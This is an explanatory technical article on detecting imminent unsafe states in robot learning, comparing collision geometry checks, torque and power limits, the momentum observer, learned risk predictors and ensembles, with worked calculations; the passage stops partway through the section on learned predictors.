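# Detecting imminent unsafe states in robot learning: rule-based checks, learned predictors and ensemble uncertainty

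## The detection problem and the three kinds of check

In robot learning, a robot acquires a skill from data, either its own trials or a person's demonstrations, instead of repeating motions that an engineer has programmed. Learning by trial involves mistakes, and a physical robot's mistakes can damage equipment or hurt someone. An unsafe state is one in which the robot is harming itself, people or its surroundings, or can no longer avoid doing so. Detectors are programs that run alongside the robot's controller and raise an alarm when such a state has begun or is close, ideally early enough for a stop or a correction to prevent or reduce the harm.

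### A robot arm at a bin

Suppose a robot arm with a two-finger gripper has to lift objects out of a bin one at a time, with a camera mounted over its shoulder. The state of this system is everything that determines what happens next, including the angles and speeds of the joints, the position of each object and how slippery each one is. Nobody can measure all of that, so the robot works from observations, mostly camera images and joint readings. An action is one command, such as to move the gripper down three centimetres and close it. The policy is the rule that turns states, or in practice observations, into actions, and in current systems it is usually a neural network. A rollout is one recorded run of a policy, from the first movement to a successful lift or a time limit.

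In reinforcement learning, the robot learns from its own rollouts. A training algorithm gives each rollout a reward, say 1 for a lifted object and 0 for an empty gripper, and adjusts the policy to increase the reward. Imitation learning fits the policy to demonstrations instead, but that policy still has to run on a real arm.

*How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ibarz, Tan and colleagues, 2020), a review by researchers mostly at Google, describes a group of seven such arms. A policy that learned only from stored data lifted unfamiliar objects in 86% of attempts, and another 28,000 grasps during further training raised that to 96%. To improve in this way, the arm has to explore by trying actions whose results nobody can yet predict. The usual method is to add random noise to its commands. Ibarz and colleagues warn that uncorrelated noise makes a robot jerk in ways that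 can damage gearboxes and motors, and that falls and collisions with itself or obstacles lead to costly repairs.

Engineers can remove some of the danger beforehand. *The Open Ant* (2026) describes a research robot with motors that are large for its size and joint limits that rule out self-collision, so random movement does it little harm. Ibarz and colleagues used a geometric fence in software for an arm that works in a bin. But the fence covers only what the engineers modelled, which leaves out the objects in the bin and a colleague's hand reaching in.

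The traditional detector is a person with a stop button. This works for one robot and one operator, but fatigue, slow reactions and cost make it impractical with several robots or round-the-clock training (Liu et al., 2026, *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*). Detectors are still needed after training. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) ran a single policy on the simple job of putting a square on a peg, and it failed in several ways. The square slipped out of the gripper early in some runs and late in others, sometimes it landed tilted, and sometimes the robot never picked it up.

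### What follows an alarm

The simplest response is to stop the arm. However, in *Robot Collisions*, a survey of how robots handle contact, Haddadin, De Luca and Albu-Schäffer (2017) point out that a robot that only freezes may trap the person it has hit. They list other reactions, including slowing down and retracting. The international standard for industrial robots (ISO, 2025) likewise treats protective stops, speed-limit monitoring, monitoring of speed and distance to people, and power and force limiting as separate functions.

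A recovery policy is a controller that takes over after an alarm and steers the robot back to safety. Above the bin, it might open the gripper, rise straight up and hand control back. Hilleli and El-Yaniv (2016), in *Deep Learning of Robotic Tasks without a Simulator*, built an early version for a car in a racing game. A network labelled each state safe or unsafe, and when the label was "unsafe", a separate safe policy steered until the danger had passed. Where no automatic response works, a person has to step in. *UniIntervene* (2026) presents a learned system for intervening during training, but people still handle the rare, unsafe or unfamiliar failures that its recovery policy cannot resolve. A response can also create a hazard. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, give the example of a delivery drone that responds to an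 alarm by landing on a busy road.

The point at which a robot "can no longer avoid" harm depends on the recovery policy available to it, as simulations in *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) show. The researchers took 66 failed runs of a vision-language-action model, a large neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. They restored the simulator to each saved moment of each run and tried again from there. Only 14 of the 66 runs contained a moment from which the policy, if left to carry on, had at least an even chance of success. That number rose to 34 when the robot could also use a scripted manoeuvre (freeze, release the object if need be, retract, resume). For a deliberately weakened policy, however, the same script reduced the number of recoverable failures from 50 of 51 to 43.

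All of those failures were time-outs. Much of the research on learned detectors counts task failures like these instead of physical harm, and a detector that predicts failed grasps well may still predict injuries such as a crushed finger poorly.

### Three families

Ibarz and colleagues name three ways of recognising that an unsafe situation is about to occur. Rule-based checks use no training data; they compare a measured or computed quantity with a limit that engineers set or derive from a formula. For example, they can test whether a command will drive the gripper into the bin wall, whether the torque (the turning force at a joint) is above its limit, or whether the motor is drawing too much power.

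A learned risk predictor is a model that uses past runs to estimate the chance of a future failure. If many jams in the bin began with a steep approach near a corner, the model can give the next such approach a high risk score, even though no engineer wrote a rule about corners.

An ensemble is a set of models trained separately on the same task. The models tend to disagree more where training data were sparse. For example, five models may give five different predictions of how a plastic bag will move when the gripper touches it. Engineers treat this disagreement as a sign of model uncertainty, which comes from a lack of training data rather than from randomness in the world.

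The three kinds of check overlap. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) use a single trained network instead of an ensemble to measure unfamiliarity, and combine the result with a measure of how uncertain the policy's proposed actions are.

Ibarz and colleagues write that rule-based checks often need "careful tuning and a rich set of onboard sensors", but they give no figures to support this. Haddadin and colleagues support the point about tuning, calling the choice of a threshold a major practical problem. However, their own methods detect contact anywhere on an arm using only the sensors already inside the robot. How much tuning and how many sensors a rule needs may therefore depend heavily on what it has to sense.

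The learned methods also have drawbacks, which Ibarz and colleagues do not compare with those of rules. According to Xu and colleagues, ensembles take a lot of computation because several models have to be trained and run, and a failure classifier needs examples of failure. One project they cite collected about 2,000 attempts over roughly two hours to get such examples. This is practical when a failure means a dropped block, but much less so when it means a broken wrist joint. Römer and colleagues note that producing failures on purpose can endanger the robot and its surroundings.

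### Danger ahead, contact and unfamiliarity

The families are defined by method, so detectors within one family may sense different things. If the gripper is descending towards the rim of the bin but has not yet touched anything, a detector that anticipates the collision can prevent it, but it needs knowledge of the surroundings. Haddadin and colleagues assign this task to a pre-collision phase and say that it typically requires additional external sensors, such as cameras. They doubt that anticipating collisions can ever be enough around people, because humans generally move about ten times as fast as a typical robot with high gear ratios.

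Once a gripper finger has touched the rim, it is too late to prevent contact. A detector that triggers when contact begins can only limit how hard and how long the arm keeps pushing. The system also has to distinguish intended contact from accidental contact, because the arm must touch objects to lift them.

Unfamiliarity does not necessarily mean that something is wrong. If a transparent bag turns up in a bin that has only ever held blocks, the camera image is out of distribution, meaning unlike the data on which the model was trained, but the policy may still work perfectly well. Römer and colleagues criticise detectors that react to novelty alone for this reason. Sinha and colleagues add that some unfamiliar inputs matter more than others. For example, a drone that fails to recognise a strange bird far away is in less danger than one that fails to recognise a nearby tree. A policy can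 also fail when everything in view is familiar. Many current policies draw their actions at random from a learned distribution, and Xu and colleagues point out that a poor draw can cause a failure by itself.

Rules can check for danger ahead (does the planned path cross the bin wall?) or for contact (has the torque jumped?). Learned predictors are mostly used to detect danger ahead, and ensembles to detect unfamiliar situations.

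### Thresholds, errors and lead time

Most detectors compute a score and raise an alarm when it crosses a threshold. A false alarm is an alarm when no failure was coming, and a miss is a failure with no alarm before it. Lead time is the time between an alarm and the failure it warns of. If high scores mean danger, lowering the threshold gives earlier alarms and fewer misses but more false alarms.

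*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) reports a small test on a real robot doing a stove task. The monitor caught 8 of 11 failures and raised a false alarm in 1 of 8 successful attempts. The median alarm came two seconds before the operator stopped the attempt, which is ample time for most arms to halt. But this lead time depends on the operator's patience, because waiting longer to stop a failing attempt makes the alarm look earlier.

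False alarms accumulate, because a detector runs many times in each rollout. Suppose the bin arm's detector runs 50 times a second and a grasp takes 20 seconds, which makes 1,000 checks. Suppose also that on a safe run each check has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm. If the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in the run is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^1000 ≈ 0.63.

A detector that is right on 99.9% of checks thus interrupts about 63% of safe runs. To interrupt only 5%, its false-alarm rate per check would have to fall from 0.1% to about 0.005%, or one in 20,000.

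In practice, the checks within a run are not independent. Two images taken a fiftieth of a second apart are nearly the same, and Sinha and colleagues stress that a learned model's inputs within one run are correlated over time. The average number of false alarms per safe run in this example stays at one, but correlation concentrates them in fewer runs. If all the checks in each half-second gave the same result, a run would contain only 40 separate chances of error, and the detector would interrupt about 4% of safe runs. If all the checks in a run gave the same result, the detector would interrupt 0.1% of safe runs, and in those the false alarm would last for the whole run.

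A rate per check is therefore of little use until someone measures the rate per run. *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) resamples whole episodes, which preserves the correlation within each one, and then chooses a threshold that limits false alarms over a long stretch of operation. Römer and colleagues use conformal calibration to set the threshold from held-out successful runs, which gives a proven bound on the false-alarm rate if new runs resemble the held-out ones. They also require two scores to cross their thresholds together, which reduces false alarms but risks misses. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) raises an alarm when either of its two detectors fires, and acknowledges that this has the opposite effect.

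How low the false-alarm rate must be depends on how disruptive an interruption is. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculated the limit for an alarm that stops the robot and resets the scene, counting the time of a typical successful attempt as a tenth of a reset. By that measure, a run that is going to fail wastes roughly a fifth of a reset before it times out, while a false alarm wastes a whole reset and a fresh attempt. Since only 11 to 14% of runs failed, even a detector that caught every failure could raise false alarms on no more than 2.0 to 3.3% of successful runs before they outweighed its savings. The calculation leaves out injury and breakage. If a missed failure could ruin a gearbox, the tolerable rate would be much higher.

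### What each kind of evidence can show

Engineers can calculate what a check could sense and what sensors, data and computing it would need, provided its assumptions hold. They can test some of those assumptions on a bench by making an arm strike a known object and measuring the delay and the force. Bench tests reveal little about the odd movements a policy makes partway through training.

Counting crashes, falls and resets during training comes closer to measuring what a detector is for, but it tests the detector and its recovery policy together, so a good recovery policy can make a mediocre detector look better than it is. Many of these training runs take place in simulation. *SafeExplorer* (2026) reports fewer falls in simulation and states that its method replaces neither emergency stops nor human supervision. Tests in unfamiliar surroundings show whether alarms remain reliable when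 conditions differ from the training data, at least for the differences the experimenters thought to try.

Comparisons on recorded runs let researchers test many detectors on identical rollouts at little expense, but the outcome of each run is already fixed. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) describe another problem in *EgoOddball*. In many collections, a successful run ends at the moment of success while a failed one continues to the time limit, so a detector can identify failures from length alone. On one pushing task, a clock with no sensor input scored 0.97 in balanced accuracy (the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes that raised no alarm), while the detector of Römer and colleagues scored 0.71. The clock lost its advantage once the scoring penalized late detection. Li and colleagues strictly distinguish predicting a failure from proving that the alarm helps,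 which requires a controlled trial of the response.

Reports from robots in use can reveal accidents that no test designer imagined. But they rarely include comparable robots that ran without a detector, so it is far easier to tell from them whether a check fired than how much harm it prevented.

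## What calculation shows about collision, torque and power checks

Calculations about rule-based checks usually assume a complete map of the surroundings or an accurate physical model of the arm.

### Testing a planned motion for collisions

A geometric check tests whether a planned motion would bring the arm too close to something. Because the arm's links have irregular shapes, engineers model each one as a slightly larger, simple solid that encloses it. *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Thumm, Pelat and Althoff, 2023) uses capsules, which are cylinders with rounded ends. A capsule contains every point within a fixed radius of a line segment. The joint angles determine the position of each capsule.

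The obstacles need a model too. The table and the bin walls can be represented as boxes whose positions an engineer measures once. The positions of moving objects have to come from cameras or other sensors.

Next, the program turns the policy's command into a predicted motion, a list of joint angles for successive moments. For each moment, it places the capsules and computes the shortest distance between each pair of bodies that could collide. For two capsules, this is the distance between their line segments minus the two radii. If a forearm has a radius of 6 cm, a pipe has a radius of 2 cm and their centre lines are 11 cm apart, the gap is 3 cm. The motion fails the test if any gap is smaller than a chosen safety distance.

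The number of pairs to check grows quickly. In *Learning Collision-free and Torque-limited Robot Trajectories based on Alternative Safe Behaviors*, Kiemel and Kröger (2022) had 36 pairs for one arm among six obstacles and 614 for a simulated humanoid with four arms. They tested each planned motion at 100 points per second with a safety distance of 1 cm. At 1 m/s a hand moves 1 cm between points, so the true gap can be up to half a centimetre smaller than the tests show. The closest distances they recorded were between 0.19 and 0.95 cm, below the safety distance partly because of this spacing and partly because the arms did not follow their commands exactly. A larger safety distance makes up for such errors but also rules out more of the space near the bin wall, where the arm has to work.

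### Stopping distance and the next step

Suppose the hand moves at 1 m/s, the system needs 50 ms to react, and the arm then brakes at 5 m/s². The hand travels

distance = speed × delay + speed² / (2 × braking) = 1 × 0.05 + 1² / (2 × 5) = 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15 m.

At 2 m/s the stopping distance is 0.50 m, more than three times the 0.15 m needed at 1 m/s, because the braking part grows with the square of the speed. An arm moving at 1 m/s takes 0.25 s to stop, and in that time a hand moving towards it at 1 m/s covers another 0.25 m, so the alarm has to come while the two are still at least 0.40 m apart.

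A check that tests only the next step doesn't account for stopping distance. Suppose the policy chooses a new action every tenth of a second, and the hand is 0.20 m from the bin wall, moving towards it at 1 m/s. The next step ends 0.10 m from the wall, so it passes. The step after that would reach the wall, so the check raises an alarm. By then the arm is already in an unsafe state, because the hand has 0.10 m left and needs 0.15 m to stop. It hits the wall at about 0.7 m/s.

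Kiemel and Kröger solve this by checking whether the robot could still brake safely after each proposed step. Every tenth of a second, a neural network proposes an acceleration for each joint. The program computes the resulting motion, adds a braking motion that brings the whole robot to rest, and runs both in a physics simulator. If no gap falls below the safety distance and no joint exceeds its torque limit, the robot carries out the proposed step. Otherwise, it carries out the braking motion that passed the test one step earlier.

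In the wall example, the program would reject the step 0.20 m from the wall, because 0.10 m of travel followed by 0.10 m of braking would bring the arm into the wall. The arm would instead brake at once and stop about 0.10 m short. There is no reaction delay to add, because the program does its calculations one step ahead. The safety argument is by induction: the robot starts at rest and takes a step only if it has a tested way of stopping at the end of that step, so it always has a tested way of stopping.

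The researchers tried this on simulated robots that had to touch as many target points as possible in eight seconds, with 900 episodes per setting. The results for a two-armed humanoid show both the benefit and the price:

| Humanoid with two arms | Episodes with a collision | Targets reached | Steps replaced by braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions, no check | 75.0% | 0.07 | – |
| Trained and run without the check | 64.8% | 18.57 | – |
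| Trained without the check, run with it | 0% | 14.86 | 23.0% |
| Trained and run with the check | 0% | 16.08 | 9.1% |
| The same, with rewards computed from planned positions | 0% | 17.60 | 7.0% |

Training with the check in place taught the network to avoid actions that would trigger braking, and in the best version the robot reached only about 5% fewer targets than it did without the check. The drop was larger when engineers added a check after training. For two industrial arms with their torque limits cut by 40%, the torque check reduced the share of episodes with a violation from 84.3% to zero, but the arms reached 27% fewer targets.

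The zeros are weaker evidence than they look because the check predicted collisions with a physics simulator and the researchers also counted collisions in simulation. An error in an obstacle's shape or a link's mass therefore had little chance to show up. The experiments confirm that the check's logic is sound when its model is accurate. Kiemel and Kröger also ran a trained network on a real industrial arm, which stopped in front of a computer monitor that they had turned into its path after training, but they report no failure count for the real arm. Their method assumes that engineers supply the position and shape of every obstacle and that no obstacle moves on its own.

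The tests can also take too long to compute. On a desktop processor, computing an eight-second episode with both tests took at most 1.6 seconds for one arm and 12.9 seconds for the four-armed humanoid. The humanoid's time is longer than the episode itself, which is too slow for real use. Testing fewer points along each motion would be faster but would require a larger safety distance.

### People and other moving obstacles

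A braking motion ends safely only if the robot is safe standing still, which it is not when a ball is flying towards it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Robot Trajectories in the Presence of Moving Obstacles* (Kiemel, Righetti and colleagues, 2024) therefore replaces the braking motion with a second neural network trained to dodge. Before each step, the program simulates the proposed action followed by a fixed number of dodging steps, and rejects the action if it finds a collision.

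They list three ways this can still fail. The robot may start in a position from which the dodging network cannot move it to safety. The simulation may end too early, as when a ball is due to arrive in 0.6 seconds but the forecast covers only half a second. Or the obstacle may behave randomly, so the simulated ball and the real one take different paths. For random obstacles, they used a network that estimates the chance of a collision, which makes the detector a learned risk predictor.

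Thumm and colleagues keep the braking motion but enlarge the obstacles. Their program computes every place a person could reach before the robot has stopped, given limits on human movement, measurement errors and delays. If this region overlaps with the space the robot will sweep while braking, the step fails the check. This guarantees that the robot will be at rest if contact occurs, though a person could still walk into the stationary arm.

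Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, applied this kind of check to policies that learn from demonstrations and produce a short series of actions at a time. When the robot brakes, it stays on the policy's planned path. For tasks that involve touch, such as taking a block from someone's hand, the check permits contact if the robot's kinetic energy is below an injury limit. The limits were 0.265 joules for a hand that is free to move away, 0.014 joules for a hand that the robot could clamp, and 0.001 joules for an eye. For an arm with an effective moving mass of 4 kg, these energies correspond to speeds of about 36, 8 and 2 cm/s.

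They ran three tasks near people or a printed face on a real arm, with 30 rollouts per setting. Without the check, the robot broke the safety condition in 56% of time steps on average, and at least once in every rollout. With the check, it never broke the condition, and the success rate hardly changed (79% without, 80% with). A violation means that the robot was too fast or too close to guarantee safety, given everything the person might have done, so the 56% does not measure time spent hitting people. Each check took 0.2 ms, so computing time was not an obstacle.

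Staying on the path mattered for the success rate. In a block-sorting task, the researchers compared their check with a control barrier function, a formula that limits how fast the arm may approach an obstacle and alters the command if necessary. The altered commands pushed the arm sideways into positions that the demonstrations did not cover, and the policy succeeded in 43% of runs instead of 80%. However, *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) points out that braking along a path cannot get the robot around an object that blocks it. That project instead allows detours and trains the policy on demonstrations that reach the goal by different routes.

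A geometric check that treats every object in view as an obstacle would prevent the gripper from grasping anything. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes a filter that reads the intended target from the internal activity of the policy's network at every step and removes it from the list of obstacles. If the filter misread the target, it would block the robot from reaching the right object and fail to protect another object from collision.

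### Limits on torque and power

A torque limit is much simpler. The controller reads the torque at each joint and raises an alarm when it exceeds a fixed value. A power limit does the same with mechanical power, which is torque multiplied by turning speed, so it flags different states.

Suppose the bin arm traps a person's hand against the bin, half a metre from the elbow joint. The elbow motor keeps pushing with 40 N·m, which puts a force of 80 N on the hand. Because the joint can't turn, the mechanical power is 40 × 0 = 0 watts, so a power limit won't trigger however long the arm keeps squeezing. A torque limit of 30 N·m would trigger at this torque.

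When the arm swings freely at 3 radians per second, about half a turn per second, the motor only has to overcome friction, for which 5 N·m may be enough. The power is then 15 watts, so the motion triggers neither the torque limit nor a power limit of, say, 50 watts. But a point 0.8 m from the joint moves at 2.4 m/s, and an arm with a moment of inertia of 2 kg·m² carries 9 joules, over thirty times the limit that Römer and colleagues used for a free hand. Only a limit on speed or kinetic energy would detect this danger before the impact.

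Electrical power is a partial exception, because a stalled motor still draws current and produces heat. But motor torque is roughly proportional to current, so limiting the current also limits the torque.

A fixed torque limit is insensitive because it has to allow for the arm's own weight. An outstretched arm of 10 kg whose centre of mass is 0.4 m from the shoulder needs about 39 N·m at the shoulder to stay up, so the limit has to be higher, perhaps 50 N·m. When the arm is folded and needs only 5 N·m, an obstacle can add 45 N·m before the alarm sounds. Haddadin and colleagues rate fixed torque limits as needing very few resources but insensitive. They describe a more sensitive industrial method, the torque tube, in which the robot first runs a motion undisturbed and records its torques. Later runs raise an alarm if their torques stray too far from the record. This suits a welding robot that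 repeats one movement all day, but a learned policy generates its motions as it runs, so there is no earlier record to compare with.

### The momentum observer

A better approach is to calculate how much torque the current motion should need, subtract that from the motor torque, and check only the difference, called the residual. For example, if a single joint's motor applies 10 N·m, the joint's angular momentum should grow by 10 units each second. If it grows by only 4, something outside the robot is pushing back with 6 N·m.

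For a whole arm, let q stand for the joint angles, v for their speeds and a for their accelerations. Without friction, the equation of motion is

M(q)·a + C(q, v)·v + g(q) = τ + τ_ext.

M is the inertia matrix, which describes how hard each joint is to accelerate in the current posture. The term with C covers the forces that moving links exert on one another, and g is the effect of gravity. The right side contains the motor torques τ and the external torques τ_ext that a contact produces. Everything except a and τ_ext is measured or computed from measurements.

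Solving for τ_ext directly requires the acceleration, but most arms measure only position. Estimating acceleration by differencing the position twice amplifies noise. At 1,000 readings a second, an error of 0.00001 radians in one reading becomes an error of around 10 rad/s² in the acceleration.

The momentum observer avoids the problem. Define the arm's generalized momentum as p = M(q)·v. Its rate of change is

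dp/dt = M·a + (dM/dt)·v.

The equation of motion gives M·a = τ + τ_ext − C·v − g. For any arm built from rigid links, one can also choose C so that dM/dt = C + Cᵀ, where Cᵀ is C with rows and columns exchanged. Putting both into the formula for dp/dt gives

dp/dt = τ + τ_ext + Cᵀ·v − g.

The acceleration has disappeared. The program now keeps its own running estimate of the momentum, p̂, and defines the residual r as the difference between actual and estimated momentum, multiplied by a gain K:

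dp̂/dt = τ + Cᵀ·v − g + r, with r = K·(p − p̂).

Subtracting the estimate from the true rate of change leaves

dr/dt = K·(τ_ext − r).

So each joint's residual follows the external torque at that joint through a first-order filter, moving towards the true value at a speed proportional to the remaining gap. The calculation does not need the joint's acceleration and works at standstill, so it also detects the trapped hand. A related method that tracks the robot's energy fails at standstill for the same reason as the power limit. When Haddadin and colleagues pushed on a resting arm, the energy signal did not react until the arm began to move, and it also missed a force at right angles to the motion.

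The momentum method began as a way to detect motor failures. De Luca's lecture slides, *Detection and isolation of robot actuation faults (and collisions)*, present a simulation of a two-joint arm whose motors fail for several seconds. The joint angles do not clearly show the failure, but the residuals reproduce the missing torque. The method can also detect collisions because they too appear as unexplained torques. The pattern of residuals across the joints also shows where a collision acts, because a contact on the fourth link leaves the residuals of the joints beyond it at zero.

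### How long the residual takes to cross the threshold

If a contact begins suddenly and then pushes with a constant torque, the solution of the filter equation is

r(t) = τ_ext·(1 − e^(−K·t)),

and the residual reaches a threshold h after

t = (1/K)·ln(τ_ext / (τ_ext − h)).

With a gain of 50 per second and a threshold of 5 N·m, a contact of 20 N·m crosses after ln(20/15)/50, or about 6 ms. A contact of 6 N·m takes ln(6/1)/50, or about 36 ms. At 1 m/s, the arm moves 6 mm in the first case and 36 mm in the second. Haddadin and colleagues found gains between 25 and 75 per second practical on their arms, which gives the following range for the same threshold:

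| External torque | Gain 25 per second | Gain 50 per second | Gain 75 per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 N·m | 12 ms | 6 ms | 4 ms |
| 10 N·m | 28 ms | 14 ms | 9 ms |
| 6 N·m | 72 ms | 36 ms | 24 ms |
| 5 N·m or less | never | never | never |

The last row matters most. A weak contact produces no alarm however long it lasts, and near the threshold a small difference in torque greatly changes the delay. The torque also depends on where the contact occurs. A force of 40 N at right angles to the arm gives 20 N·m at a joint 50 cm away, but only 4 N·m at a joint 10 cm away.

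A higher gain would shorten all of these times, and in simulation Haddadin and colleagues needed at least 500 per second for nearly immediate detection. But on a real arm, a high gain lets through more sensor noise. *Fast Contact Detection via Fusion of Joint and Inertial Sensors* (2025) describes the same trade-off for another type of robot and warns of false alarms. Engineers can also require the residual to stay above the threshold for a minimum time. De Luca uses 20 ms in one experiment with noisy motor signals, which would raise the 6 ms above to 26 ms. These times are calculated for a rigid arm, and bench tests show how much flexible joints and sensor delays add.

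### What pushes the threshold up

With a perfect model, the residual would be zero until something touched the arm, and the threshold could be close to zero. In practice, the residual also reflects every torque that the model leaves out, so the threshold has to be higher. Haddadin and colleagues set it by running the robot without contact for a long time, recording the largest residual at each joint and adding a margin. In one experiment, the thresholds were 9 N·m at the shoulder and 1.75 N·m at the wrist. Thresholds set this way may not suit a robot in training, because its policy changes and may later move the arm in ways that the calibration runs did not cover.

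Payload is the easiest source of error to calculate. Suppose the bin arm picks up a 1 kg object 0.7 m from the shoulder, and the object's mass is missing from the model. The object adds 9.8 × 0.7 ≈ 6.9 N·m, so a threshold of 5 N·m produces a false alarm about 26 ms after the full weight comes onto the gripper. The object's weight can also mask a real contact. If an obstacle pushes up with 10 N·m while the object pulls down with 6.9 N·m, the residual settles at 3.1 N·m and no alarm sounds. If engineers raise the threshold to 12 N·m to stop the false alarms, a 20 N·m contact takes 18 ms to detect instead of 6 ms, and a 10 N·m contact is never detected.

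Friction is less predictable because it changes with speed, load and temperature. Torque sensors placed behind the gearbox avoid most of the motor's friction, but they add cost. An arm without them has to estimate torque from motor current, so the residual includes all the motor and gear friction unless the model removes it.

*Learning-Enhanced Observer for Sensorless Task-Null-Space Compliant Control* (Chen, Pan and Toker, 2026) reports such errors for a real arm that wiped a bowl while a person pushed against its body. A momentum observer with a gain of 10 estimated the force at the arm's hand with a root-mean-square error of 7.5 N and a maximum error of 12.3 N, although the researchers had collected their data at applied forces of only 0 to 4 N. A small neural network trained to correct the estimate reduced these errors to 0.7 N and 1.9 N.

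Part of the original error came from the person's pushes, which a collision detector should report, so the test overstates the problem for collision detection. The correction required 355,000 samples collected with a force sensor on the hand, and Chen and colleagues caution that they tried only a limited range of motions and disturbances. A rule-based check with a learned correction has the same weakness in unfamiliar conditions as other learned models.

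Another way to keep the threshold low is to combine the residual with a second condition. In *Steerable and Reactive Grasping Through Modular Design with a Three-Point Interface* (2026), a robot hand registers contact when a finger has almost stopped and the estimated external torque is above a limit. Errors that appear only during fast motion therefore cause no false alarms. This works well for a hand closing on an object, because contact stops the finger. The same rule would miss contact when an arm brushes past someone without slowing down.

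### Sensors and blind spots

The sensors that each check needs follow from the quantities in its formula:

| Check | What it needs while running | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric check with braking motion | Joint positions; position and shape of every obstacle, from a map or cameras | Anything absent from the map or hidden from the cameras |
| Torque limit | Motor current or joint torque | Fast, free swings; contacts hidden in the margin for the arm's own weight |
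| Power limit | Motor current or joint torque; joint speed | Clamping at standstill; fast swings at low torque |
| Momentum observer | Motor current or joint torque; joint position and speed; a model of the arm's masses, gravity and friction | Every danger before contact; contacts weaker than the threshold |

The complaint that rule-based checks need a rich set of sensors thus applies mainly to geometric checks in changing surroundings. The other checks take effort to build the model and set the thresholds.

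Geometric checks that rely on cameras can miss hidden objects. *VLPSA* (2026) reports a filter that protects a whole robot arm, including the object in its grip, while a vision-language-action model controls the arm. The filter improved collision avoidance in every case tested, but it was still limited because the cameras could not see behind other objects. In the bin, the gripper hides the spot it is reaching for. The momentum observer would detect an unseen object there only when the arm hit it.

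A robot can cause harm without a collision or an unusual torque. For example, a robot that carries a full cup of water over a laptop passes all four checks, even if it tilts the cup. *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) adds rules for such cases. A language model receives the names of the object in the gripper and the objects nearby, and it returns combinations to avoid, such as "water above laptop". The program then extends the laptop's shape upwards so that the space above it counts as an obstacle. The check is still a distance test, so it can locate the forbidden space exactly. But the program has no rule for a danger that the language model fails to list, and it applies the wrong rule when the camera system mislabels an object.

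A torque check can also miss damage to fragile goods because it does not account for what the arm is touching. At a distance of 0.7 m from the joint, a threshold of 5 N·m corresponds to a force of about 7 N, which is harmless to a person's forearm but may damage a ripe raspberry. Engineers could lower the threshold for delicate objects, but friction and payload errors are often too large to allow this.

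### Torque limits tied to expected damage

A robot that has just moved from simulation to a real workplace will make mistakes that none of these checks prevent. Held, McCarthy and colleagues (2017), in *Probabilistically Safe Policy Transfer*, proposed limiting such a robot's torque until it has shown that it behaves well. They adjust the limit after every round of training to keep expected damage within a set budget.

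The method needs a rule that defines unsafe behaviour. In their experiments the robot had to swirl a cup without tilting it too far, and the unsafety rate was the share of time steps in which it broke this rule. They assumed that the worst damage in such a step is proportional to the torque limit. Leaving out the constant, this gives

unsafety rate × torque limit ≤ damage budget,

so the highest permissible torque limit is the budget divided by the unsafety rate. With the budget of 0.5 N·m that they used in simulation, a policy that tilts the cup too far half of the time may use 1 N·m, and one that does so a sixth of the time may use 3 N·m.

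The rate measured in the last round is out of date as soon as training changes the policy, so the method adds two worst-case terms to it. The first is the probability that the policy outputs a torque above the old limit, since a higher limit would now allow that torque. The second is the share of actions that the latest update may have changed. The training algorithm restricts how far one update can move the policy, and this term is about 0.13 at the setting used on the new robot. If the measured rate is 0.10 and the first term is 0.02, the method uses a rate of 0.25 and allows 2 N·m, whereas the measured rate alone would have allowed 5 N·m.

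Held and colleagues tested this in simulation by making the arm much lighter than the one on which the policy had trained. Over five runs, the full method kept expected damage within the budget, while versions missing one or both of the extra terms exceeded it. With other budgets, a few runs of the full method exceeded the budget because each round contained only five short episodes, too few to measure the rate well. The method is also slow because it raises the limit cautiously, by at most 5% per round. Going from the initial 0.1 N·m to the maximum of 3 N·m takes at least 70 rounds, or nearly an hour of motion.

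On a real two-armed robot, friction was so high that the researchers had to start with a torque limit of 1.8 N·m, although the budget was 1.3. This broke the method's starting condition, which requires the first limit to be below the budget so that even a policy that is always unsafe stays within it. Expected damage remained within the budget in all three runs, but at the start this depended on the policy breaking the tilt rule in fewer than 72% of steps. In a separate test with a cup full of almonds, the robot spilled an average of 7.8 almonds in about eight minutes, compared with 18.2 without torque limits.

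Spilled almonds are better evidence than the expected-damage figures because they are actual damage that can be counted. The figures are based on the assumption that harm grows in proportion to torque, which the researchers did not test and which is doubtful for a cracked glass or an injured eye. A low torque limit also reduces how hard a motor can brake. A joint with a moment of inertia of 2 kg·m² turning at 3 radians per second needs two seconds to stop if its motor is limited to 3 N·m. A geometric check used with such a limit has to plan braking motions with the reduced torque, or its stopping distances will be far too short.

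## What calculation shows about learned predictors and ensembles

A learned risk predictor's score is harder to interpret than a distance or a torque, but engineers can calculate what it means, how early it can trigger an alarm and how many runs they need to set a threshold.

### Labelling past runs

The simplest learned predictor is a classifier that estimates the chance of a failure within the next H steps. Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, trained one for a small drone and a model car. They cut the recorded runs into overlapping stretches of H steps and labelled each stretch 1 if it contained a collision and 0 otherwise. Each training example combined the camera image at the start of a stretch, the commands that followed, and the label.

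The network turns the image and the commands into a single number y, and the logistic function turns y into a probability:

L(y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−y)).

An output of 0 means a 50% chance of collision, −3 means about 5% and +3 about 95%. Training adjusts the network to give high probabilities to stretches labelled 1 and low probabilities to the rest.

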